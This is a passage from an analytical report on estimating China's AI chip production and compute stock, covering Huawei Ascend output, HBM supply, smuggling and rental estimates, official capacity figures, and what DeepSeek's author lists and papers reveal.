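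Making 1.5 million working chips at that yield means starting almost 1.9 million packages, or about 156,000 a month. If each interposer has an area of 2,000 mm², a guess based on the size of the dies and the memory around them, the wafer formula gives about 20 per wafer, so Huawei would need nearly 8,000 wafers of interposers a month. That estimate is probably too high, because the 950PR may not need an interposer of this kind. The larger problem is that there is no reliable figure for Chinese capacity to compare it with.

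Most of the indirect evidence suggests that packaging isn't the tightest limit on output. Chinese companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of experience assembling chips for foreign customers, and export controls don't cover many packaging machines. But experience with ordinary packages doesn't guarantee good yields on very large ones. If packaging turned out to be the bottleneck, Epoch's memory-based forecasts would still be useful as upper limits.

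Stacking DRAM into HBM is a separate packaging problem. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC and CXMT team up to accelerate Chinese domestic HBM production* describes Tongfu as moving into this work, although Tongfu's filings mention only packaging ordinary DRAM and flash memory. CXMT is building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai for at least $2.5 billion, with a reported capacity of about 30,000 "units" a month. If the units were finished stacks, the plant could supply only 90,000 Ascend 950DTs a year, which seems far too few for the money. They are more likely to be wafers, since SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026. The plant's opening would be good evidence that Chinese HBM was moving beyond samples.

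Orders for chipmaking machines are harder to interpret because they can reflect China's plans more than its current output of AI chips. China's share of sales at Besi, which makes equipment for a technique called hybrid bonding, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. But Huawei doesn't plan to stack the logic dies of its Ascend chips this way until 2030, and Chinese flash memory makers already use hybrid bonding.

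### Which assumptions matter most

Changing one assumption at a time shows how sensitive the 2026 total is to each:

| Change | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.5 million |
| Huawei makes half as many 950PRs | 1.13 million |
| No Chinese HBM reaches finished chips in time | 1.26 million |
| Nobody smuggled any HBM in 2025 or 2026 | 1.27 million |
| Huawei got 70% of the stockpile | 1.37 million |
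| Huawei got 90% of the stockpile | 1.63 million |
| CXMT made HBM at its year-end rate all year, with no delay | 2.22 million |

The number of 950PRs is the assumption most worth checking. CXMT's timing could change the total more, but the recent reports make that very unlikely. If Huawei made half as many 950PRs and Chinese HBM arrived too late, the total would fall to about 890,000 chips (560,000 H100e), not much more than the number of chips Epoch estimates Huawei made in 2025.

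The figure of 750,000 950PRs comes from reports of Huawei's own plans. Epoch's total closely matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends, as Epoch notes, but this is weak confirmation because half of Epoch's total was already a Huawei target. Huawei may miss its target, and it has reasons to sound confident to customers. But *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand.

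Revenue provides a check that doesn't depend on memory. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026. Divided among the estimated 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 each. Blablová and Rahman give a price of around $16,000 for the older 910B, and Epoch assumes $20,000 for the 950DT. At $16,000 each, $12 billion would pay for only 750,000 chips. Huawei may charge much less for the 950PR, and the revenue may leave out chips that it keeps for its own data centers, such as Horinger. The figures for 2025, $7.5 billion and about 800,000 chips, give a similarly low average of $9,400, so either one of these explanations applies in both years or both production estimates are too high.

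### Earlier forecasts and their record

The table compares the main estimates of Huawei's output.

| Source | Date | For 2025 | For 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | none |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | about 300,000 without more foreign HBM |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million |
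| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

If Epoch is right about 2025, the Commerce Department's estimate was too low by a factor of at least four. The department may have counted only chips with logic dies made in China. Huawei was still using its stock of nearly 3 million dies from TSMC, so it could finish many more Ascends than it could have with SMIC's dies alone. Without knowing how the department reached its figure, outsiders can't tell whether it used a narrower definition or got the number wrong.

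Huawei reportedly planned to make 300,000 to 400,000 chips in 2025, and McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, based his median case on the upper figure. Blablová and Rahman had cited the same 400,000 target in July but thought actual production might be lower. McGuire described 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, although Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. He also said SemiAnalysis forecast only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. He seems to have mixed up the years, because Patel and colleagues gave 250,000 to 300,000 as the number of 910Cs that CXMT's HBM could support in 2026.

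Epoch's later figure for 2025 almost exactly matches SemiAnalysis's, but it isn't an independent check, since Epoch takes much of its evidence on memory from SemiAnalysis. Huawei's own statements are a slightly better check. According to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026), Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C "super-nodes", which link many chips together. The standard version has 384 chips, so that would be at least 384,000 910Cs, not counting any sold in smaller systems. This is hard to reconcile with the lowest estimates, but it includes chips from 2026 and depends on Huawei's honesty. It is also compatible with a 2025 total well below 800,000.

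The forecasts for 2026 differ mainly in how they treat memory. Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025 and to depend on CXMT after that. They forecast 250,000 to 300,000 chips using Chinese HBM, close to Epoch's 240,000. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because they assumed 2 million stacks at eight per chip, while the 950DT needs only four. The other 1.26 million chips in Epoch's total use foreign HBM or none.

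Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory such as LPDDR as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. Huawei then designed a chip with slower memory for the part of inference that depends least on bandwidth. HBM was scarce, as the analysts said, but they were wrong to treat the shortage as a limit on every chip. American intelligence made a similar mistake about Soviet centrifuges in 1964.

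These disagreements hardly affect the comparison with Nvidia. McGuire's high case gives Huawei about 4% of Nvidia's computing capacity in 2026, and the top of Epoch's range is only 6%. The disagreements matter more for estimating what China could do with the chips. If Huawei's customers put the chips together instead of spreading them among many data centers, Epoch's 880,000 H100e would be enough for almost nine clusters the size of the one that trained Grok 4, and the lower case of 560,000 would be enough for five.

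### Other Chinese chipmakers

Besides Huawei, the Chinese companies Cambricon, Biren, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips. Epoch puts Huawei's share of China's domestic AI computing output at 80%, which would make the national total for 2026 about 1.1 million H100e, a little under 5% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei's share were only 60%, the total would be nearly 1.5 million. An error in Huawei's share could therefore matter as much as many of the errors in the estimate of Huawei's own output.

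The other companies face the same memory shortage. Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs made it harder to expand production. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as its rivals buy more. For estimates of China's total output, that split matters less than how much HBM CXMT makes, because a stack that Huawei doesn't get will probably go into a Cambricon or Alibaba chip.

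Capacity to make logic chips could also shift between companies. Huawei is building its own chip factories, and Patel and colleagues expect this to free some of SMIC's capacity for Cambricon, whose chips are popular with ByteDance. Satellite images might show Huawei's new factories, but not that SMIC had given Huawei's old production slots to another company.

Smaller chip designers can avoid HBM. Axera makes an inference chip that runs on LPDDR, and PieceMakers is working on bonding ordinary DRAM directly onto the processor. These chips could not replace Ascend chips in large training runs, but they could do a good deal of everyday inference, and an estimate based on HBM supply would miss them.

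## Tracing imported, smuggled and installed chips

China gets its computing capacity from chips made in its own factories, foreign chips imported legally, smuggled chips and chips rented in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates the total from all four sources at about 2.8 million H100e. Slightly more than half of that comes from smuggling and rentals, for which the evidence is poor.

### The stock account

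The calculation works like any other inventory:

chips in the country = domestic production + legal imports + smuggled chips − exports − retired chips

chips its companies can use = chips in the country + capacity rented abroad

ChinaTalk's entries show how much the quality of the evidence varies.

| Entry | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports, analysts' estimates |
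| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Nvidia's and AMD's accounts |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Indictments, press reports |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Reported clusters, tender documents |

Legal imports are the easiest to estimate because export controls led Nvidia and AMD to design special chips for China, and almost all sales of those models are to Chinese buyers. Estimates are least certain for the period before October 2022, when Nvidia sold the same A100 chip worldwide. ChinaTalk estimates that about 198,000 of them went to China.

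ChinaTalk deducts nothing for exports or retired chips. Exports hardly matter, since Huawei has reportedly offered foreign customers only a few thousand Ascends. Chip failures could matter more, because if 10% of the 1.8 million H100e inside China had failed, the loss would be about as large as the whole range for legal imports.

The low and high ends of the overall range, 1.8 million and 4.8 million H100e, are almost exactly the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures. This range would be right if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, some should cancel out, and a 90% range would be closer to 2.2–4 million.

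ChinaTalk also published a separate estimate based on the computing needed to train and serve China's models, which came to roughly 2.8 million too. The two analysts compared notes only after finishing, so the match is encouraging, but the ranges are so wide that luck probably explains much of it.

### Epoch AI's worldwide ledger

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Both figures are almost certainly in H100 equivalents (H100e) rather than chips, because the dataset behind them, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, measures capacity in H100e. The dataset's entry for China, 1.12 million, also only makes sense in that unit. It matches the sum of Epoch's estimates of about 400,000 H100e of official Nvidia chips, 700,000 from Huawei and 20,000 from AMD. A count of chips would be higher, because China bought about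 1.5 million Nvidia H20s alone, each equal to only 0.15 H100e.

Epoch AI estimated most owners' purchases and did not follow individual chips to their buyers, so "traced" is also too strong a word. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the total, or about 14.3 million H100e. Adding 550,000 for xAI and 850,000 for the cloud company CoreWeave gives 15.7 million.

CoreWeave publishes its power capacity, so it is a useful test of estimating computing capacity from power. Epoch estimated that CoreWeave's running data centers held about 781,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Multiplying their 850 MW by the computing capacity per megawatt at the Abilene site gives 734,000, only 6% less. Chinese companies don't publish enough data for a similar check.

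About 4.5 million H100e remain untraced. Of these, 1.12 million are in China and have known suppliers, but Epoch doesn't divide them among individual companies. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects outside the United States, and firms such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e of training capacity in 2025.

That 3.36 million probably includes smuggled chips as well, because Epoch leaves them out of China's official entry and assumes they didn't come from the largest buyers. If its median smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100e is right, about a fifth of the "other" category is in China. The "other" category is also where a state could most easily have hidden a large cluster.

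The 20.2 million figure covers sales through the end of 2025. It updates Epoch's earlier total of roughly 15 million, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026. In October 2026, Epoch AI added a dataset that uses customs records to sort chips by country. It puts 72% of the computing capacity added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. China's official share in the ownership data is 5.5% of the world total, but adding the median smuggling estimate raises it to nearly 9%.

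### Legal Nvidia sales in November 2026

Licensed exports of Nvidia's data center chips to China have stopped, at least for now. In January 2026 the US government began considering applications to sell the H200, which has the same peak speed as an H100 but more memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions, which included testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use.

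Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its sales forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

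Beijing was already blocking most of the trade. Two people familiar with the matter said about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If the whole stockpile entered mainland China, it would add 600,000 H100e, more than all the legal imports in ChinaTalk's account.

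That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, 600,000 H200s would cost $18 billion, while $2.4 billion would pay for only 80,000. Nvidia may still own most of the stockpile, it may have sold some of it in earlier quarters, or the sources may be wrong. An analyst who used Nvidia's Chinese revenue to measure imports could wrongly include chips still in a Hong Kong warehouse.

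Sales of weaker products may continue. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. These figures cover orders rather than deliveries, but a count limited to data center chips would leave these cards out.

### Estimates of smuggling

The three main estimates all rely on simulations that draw thousands of random values for each uncertain input.

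| Source | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 17,000 to 772,000 |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, models two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots of chips from resellers and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company as a front, order large numbers of servers, and re-export some of them.

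CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. This is weak support for the median of 140,000, because several sellers could have been advertising the same chips, or chips they didn't have. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes two estimates and averages them. For the resale estimate, it multiplies the number of dealers in China by the chips each one sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who smuggle chips without a dealer. The median is about 700,000 H100e. The diversion estimate, with a median of 530,000, starts from cases in indictments and news reports:

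smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The last term, the detection rate, matters most. The allegations add up to about 282,000 H100e. Suppose 160,000 of those reached China. If investigators and journalists detected 80% of all smuggling, the true total would be 200,000. At a detection rate of 25% it would be 640,000, and at 10% it would be 1.6 million. Epoch uses roughly this range, with a median of about 25%. It bases the range partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but there is no strong reason to expect chip smugglers to be caught as often as tax evaders.

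The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch adapted CNAS's model for its resale estimate. The estimates also rely on many of the same news reports. Epoch's total is higher than ChinaTalk's largely because Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer and much faster Blackwell generation.

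### Why court cases don't give a total

Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing capacity in Epoch's list of allegations. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent servers on to China. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million of the servers in China, but it also alleges that most of those the front company ordered at the defendants' direction ended up there. When the case became public, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100 equivalents.

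The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg, cited by Epoch, reported that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 or so may have gone to China, though Epoch allows that possibly none of them did.

Most of the other American cases are far smaller. One that ended in a plea deal involved 1,776 H100s. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three people with fraud over servers worth $390 million.

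Proven deliveries give only a minimum for the number of smuggled chips, because smugglers who aren't caught leave no court record. Cases also take a long time to become public. Their number depends on how many investigators are looking, so a sudden rise in prosecutions could mean either more smuggling or more investigators. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while the Commerce Department's export enforcement budget was $55 million a year.

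Allegations don't establish a minimum, because courts may reject them. Chips seized by customs are evidence of attempted smuggling, but they don't count toward China's stock because they never reach their buyers.

### Customs and procurement records

Trade statistics can provide evidence of smuggling even when no smuggler is caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could easily produce this gap. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal in China, so a smuggler has to deceive Malaysian officials but can declare the servers truthfully to Chinese ones.

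At the prices Epoch uses for the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference is equivalent to about 180,000 H100e. But smuggling may not explain all of it. Some of the servers may not contain AI chips, and two countries often record the same shipment differently, especially if it passes through a third country.

Other trade figures are more ambiguous. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier. Malaysia was building large data centers, so much of that equipment may have stayed there. The same month, Malaysia's trade minister said Washington had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received, according to Fortune (2025).

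Individual records can prove that a route exists but are nearly useless for estimating its size. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The shipments were worth $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian data. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. It counted only chips named in the documents, so it would have missed any bought under a contract for an unspecified "server".

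### Capacity rented abroad

Rented capacity is the largest entry in ChinaTalk's account and one of the least certain. ChinaTalk lists the clusters that Chinese companies reportedly use or are building abroad, assigns each a range, and adds an allowance for undiscovered ones. The largest single uncertainty is about a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers, and none would answer.

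Chinese companies can probably use this capacity for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but that delay matters between chips working on the same model, not between a data center and the engineers who control it. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home.

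Rentals also create a risk of double counting. Epoch's ledger lists a rented chip under the cloud company that owns it, so an analyst who added China's rentals to the world total would count those chips twice. Similarly, if Megaspeed's missing chips are in another Malaysian building and Chinese customers rent them, they are rented capacity, not smuggled chips.

The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that on November 16, 2026, the Trump administration moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centers that plan to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. The limits may slow the growth of such rentals, but they won't reveal how much Chinese companies already rent.

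### Planned data centers in Xinjiang

Analysts can check smuggling estimates against plans for specific data centers. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported, based on investment approvals, tender documents and company filings, that Chinese companies intended to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in the country's western deserts, most of them in Xinjiang. Two former senior American officials told Bloomberg they thought China had only about 25,000 restricted chips in total.

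The documents show what the developers wanted, which may differ from what they obtained. A developer may name Nvidia's best chips to win approval or attract investors, then install something else. But the plans are hard to reconcile with the officials' figure unless dozens of developers were badly wrong about what they could buy. The plans fit more easily with CNAS's median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, although they would have required most of those chips.

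Reporters who visited Xinjiang saw construction but could not establish that the chips had arrived. A later visit or a good satellite image could test the plan further by showing how much cooling the finished sites have. At Epoch's figure of about 1,470 watts of IT power per H100, the planned 115,000 chips would need about 170 MW, the same as Huawei's three working buildings at Horinger. Cooling for only 30 MW would mean that most of the plan could not have been carried out. If the sites had enough cooling for 170 MW, an observer would still need delivery records or a witness to confirm that the chips came from Nvidia.

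### China's official totals

The Chinese government publishes figures for computing capacity, but they are hard to compare with estimates in H100e. A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which a reader of ChinaTalk's estimate pointed out, puts the country's AI computing capacity at 1,590 exaFLOPS (1.59 × 10²¹ operations per second) at the end of 2025.

The reader's comment doesn't give the numerical precision, meaning how many bits the chips use for each number. Chips work faster with fewer bits, so the same total can imply very different amounts of hardware:

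| If the total is in | Speed of one H100 | Implied capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations | 1.98 petaFLOPS | 0.8 million H100e |
| 16-bit operations | 0.99 petaFLOPS | 1.6 million H100e |
| 32-bit operations | 0.07 petaFLOPS | about 24 million H100e |

The last figure exceeds Epoch's estimate for the whole world, so 32-bit precision is very unlikely. The 16-bit figure is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million H100e inside China, but treating this match as confirmation would mean choosing the precision because it gives the expected answer.

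The official total may also cover different equipment. Companies with smuggled chips have good reason not to report them, while local governments may count capacity still under construction. Broader official totals for all computing power include ordinary servers, which are of little use for training AI models. To make the AI figure comparable with H100e, Beijing would have to publish the numerical precision used and a breakdown by chip model.

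## Researchers, publications and procurement notices

Author lists, research papers and military purchasing notices contain some information about who is using China's AI chips, what they are trying to build, and how interested the army is in the results. Even an exact count of the chips would not provide this information, and much of it is free to read. These sources are a good guide to a program's people and priorities, but there is very little evidence that they help predict what the program will achieve.

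### DeepSeek's staff, from its author lists

AI companies often list almost everyone who worked on a model as an author of the paper describing it, so the paper is also a partial staff list. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) collected the 223 names on five papers that DeepSeek published between January 2024 and January 2025. They looked the names up in OpenAlex, a catalog of research publications, to find each person's papers, citations and past institutions. They found profiles for 211 people and career histories for 201.

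More than half of the 201 researchers had only had Chinese affiliations. Of the 49 who had spent time at an American institution, 31 had stayed just one year. The Hoover Institution (2026), which had published the first study, added two more papers in June 2026, the later one dated April 2026.

| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
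| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 | 80 |
| Authors on every paper | 31 | 31 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

For someone monitoring a rival, the most useful result is probably the list of 31 people who appear on all seven papers. Anyone on all seven was also on the first five, so these should be the same 31 people who appeared on all of the first five, which suggests that DeepSeek's core team has been very stable. But a credit doesn't prove that someone still works there, because a paper can list people who left before it came out.

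The career histories are less reliable than the names. Many Chinese researchers have the same name when it is written in Latin letters, so a catalog can easily merge two people into one. Zegart and Johnston's data list DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer center in Texas and the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen. One core contributor to R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, supposedly worked for a British branch of Pharmaron, which does research for drug companies. Four authors had apparently never studied or worked in China, which would be odd for staff of a Chinese company. A few of these people may have had unusual careers, but mix-ups seem more likely.

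The two studies also differ on the core team. The first reports that 14 members had no affiliation outside China, while the update reports ten. If the team is the same 31 people, at least four of them went from having no foreign affiliation on record to having one in about a year. The update gives the team's earlier median as roughly 700 citations, but the original report gives 501. Corrections to the catalog could explain both differences.

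Mistaking a DeepSeek engineer for someone abroad makes the staff look more international than they are, so the main finding, that most of them trained in China, is probably right. The figures for how long people spent in America and how many went home are much less reliable.

Zegart and Johnston also use citations to challenge the idea that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced staff. One of their measures is the h-index. A researcher with an h-index of 7 has seven papers with at least seven citations each. The median DeepSeek author had an h-index of 7 and 249 citations, compared with 6 and 338 for the 265 people listed as authors on a document that OpenAI released with its o1 model. By these measures, the two groups had about the same experience. Zegart and Johnston also say that many of DeepSeek's central contributors had stronger publication records, but they compare a core team of 31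 with OpenAI's entire author list, which presumably includes people in minor roles.

Neither study compares DeepSeek with Chinese laboratories that had similar staff but produced nothing remarkable, so neither can show which features of the team, if any, could have predicted its success.

### Travel limits on AI researchers

Beijing has restricted the foreign travel of nuclear scientists and prominent academics for years, and it now treats some AI researchers in private companies the same way. In 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, the authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but did not forbid it. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report from May 2026, says some people at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval before any trip abroad. Officials decide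 who needs approval based on a person's importance to the country rather than just their rank or employer.

China extended the restrictions to their families in September 2026. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), also from Bloomberg, reports that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives need approval even for short trips. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and neither gives the number of people affected.

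New border regulations took effect the same month. Citizens who endanger national security through illegal activity overseas can lose the right to leave China for six months to three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026). The regulations set no maximum exit ban for people who break technology export rules, according to Macau Daily Times' *China tightens exit controls, citing security and fraud risks*. A trade lawyer quoted in that article thinks the wording gives officials a lot of discretion over private-sector staff. China's internet regulator says the regulations do not target ordinary travelers with legitimate reasons to go abroad.

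A list of everyone who needs permission would be extremely useful to a foreign intelligence agency because it would show whom Beijing considers irreplaceable. The public has learned only the names of a few companies, all of them already famous. DeepSeek's staff became subject to the approval requirement after the company released R1 in January 2025, and Bloomberg reported the requirement more than a year after that release.

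Exit bans have been slightly better at predicting government decisions. While Chinese officials were investigating Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, they barred two of its co-founders from leaving China. In April 2026 the government blocked the deal. The bans were an accurate warning about the sale, but they provided no information about Manus's technology.

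A researcher's disappearance from public life is even harder to interpret. Feng Yanghe, a Chinese expert on military AI, died in a car crash in 2023, and state media publicized his death, according to The Washington Times (2023). If state media had not reported it, a foreign analyst who noticed his absence could easily have concluded that he had moved to secret work.

Ordinary turnover would also conceal a small secret project. Suppose 10% of DeepSeek's 356 authors drop out of its papers each year because they change jobs, become managers or do unpublished work. A government could recruit ten of those roughly 36 people without anyone noticing. A whole team disappearing at once would be better evidence, but there is no well-known case of outsiders discovering a secret AI project this way.

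### What papers reveal about methods

Counting papers is the simplest way to measure a country's research, but the result depends heavily on how the analyst groups institutions. By direct affiliation, Peking University is linked to 20 of DeepSeek's authors, the most of any institution, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences is linked to 18. If the academy's 153 subsidiary institutions are included, its total rises to 53. Neither count shows whether the academy contributed anything to DeepSeek's models.

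Citation counts are some guide to influence, but they lag behind it. The median DeepSeek author's citations more than doubled in about a year, partly because so many researchers cited the company's 2025 papers. The comparison isn't exact, since 133 more people had joined the pool, but the core team's median also rose sharply. A high citation count in 2026 therefore mostly reflects a success that was already widely known.

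Author networks can give earlier information. The analyst links people who have written papers together and looks for groups that keep reappearing. In June 2024 DeepSeek published a paper on a coding model with 39 contributors, four of them labeled "core". Seven months later, all four were among the 18 core contributors to R1. An analyst who had mapped these links could have named some of R1's main developers in advance, but would not have known that R1 was coming.

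The text of a paper can be more revealing than its author list. Zegart and Johnston wrongly describe the five papers they studied as all of DeepSeek's openly available research. The company had published others, including a February 2024 paper on mathematics that introduced the training method it later used for R1. A careful reader could have learned the technique almost a year before R1 was released, though not how well it would work on a much larger model.

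Some papers also disclose how much computing a model took. DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model underlying R1, reports that V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token, a short piece of text. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800. Readers can check whether these figures fit together. A common rule of thumb puts the training computation at six operations per parameter per token:

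6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

2.788 million hours × 3,600 ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 1.0 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip

That is about a sixth of the H800's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, or a third of its peak in 16-bit. Both are believable for a real training run. The check would catch a careless exaggeration, but a company trying to deceive readers could invent figures that passed it.

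Accurate disclosures can still mislead. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the V3 run cost about $5.6 million, close to the $6 million reported in headlines. DeepSeek said its figure covered only the final run. Zegart and Johnston cite expert estimates that the company's true computing costs were nearer half a billion dollars, about 90 times as much. Anyone who took DeepSeek's figure for the total would have greatly underestimated the resources behind the model.

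Companies also have reasons to distort or withhold information. A low reported training cost impresses customers and investors, and a company with smuggled chips would want to understate how many it has. A company with a very good method may prefer to keep it secret.

Even an honest and complete paper describes past work. With 2,000 chips, the V3 run would have taken 58 days, and DeepSeek then had to test the model and write the paper before it could report the result. A few months is therefore a reasonable minimum delay, and the experiments that led to the design must be older. Author lists also lag: DeepSeek's January 2024 paper listed 53 people from its business, compliance, data annotation and design teams, but not as authors. Forty of them became authors on later papers, the first of which came out in May.

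### Why silence is weak evidence in AI

Georgy Flerov inferred that the United States had an atomic bomb project because physics papers had stopped appearing. The same inference is much weaker in AI, because companies also withhold their methods to keep competitors from copying them. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* contrasts V4, which anyone can download and modify, with the closed systems of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An analyst in Beijing who treated every closed system as a sign of a secret government program would suspect all three American companies.

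Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a laboratory is working on a secret state project. If 90% of laboratories on such projects would stop publishing their methods, and 60% of ordinary ones would too, silence raises the chance only to about 7%. If just 5% of ordinary laboratories would stop publishing, silence raises it to almost 50%. Physics in the early 1940s was probably closer to the second case.

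Sudden silence from a Chinese laboratory would be more informative, because several of the leading ones are usually open about their work. The Hoover Institution counts five foundational papers from DeepSeek in the 13 months to January 2025 and only two in the next 15 months. The drop could reflect growing secrecy, or DeepSeek may be taking longer over each major model. The count leaves out the company's smaller papers, however, and DeepSeek still released V4 openly.

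Chinese law may soon give researchers another innocent reason not to publish. On October 16, 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), China would ban exports of 14 of them and require licenses for the other 26. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 concern AI. The draft covers core technology for models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance.

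The draft exempts open-source technology and research that is already public, and promises automatic licenses for exports involving open-source AI. But a company with a very large new model might still withhold its weights, the learned parameters that others need to run it, until it knows how officials will interpret the rules. An outsider could mistake that caution for secrecy about a breakthrough.

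The ministries gave the public until November 15 to comment, but exporters of the listed technologies have had to register since the day of the announcement, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). In ChinaTalk's view, Beijing wants to use the registration data to decide what to license. The data would also be useful to foreign analysts, but they presumably won't have access to it.

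### Chinese military tenders

Chinese defense writings describe the army's modernization as three overlapping phases, the last of which is "intelligentization", according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. Purchasing notices are better evidence of what the army wants than doctrine like this, because they commit officers to spending money on something specific.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of these notices openly. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of its requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They concentrated on systems for command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. The security company Rescana, in its review *Learning about China’s Military AI Wish List*, puts the number of requests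 at over 9,000.

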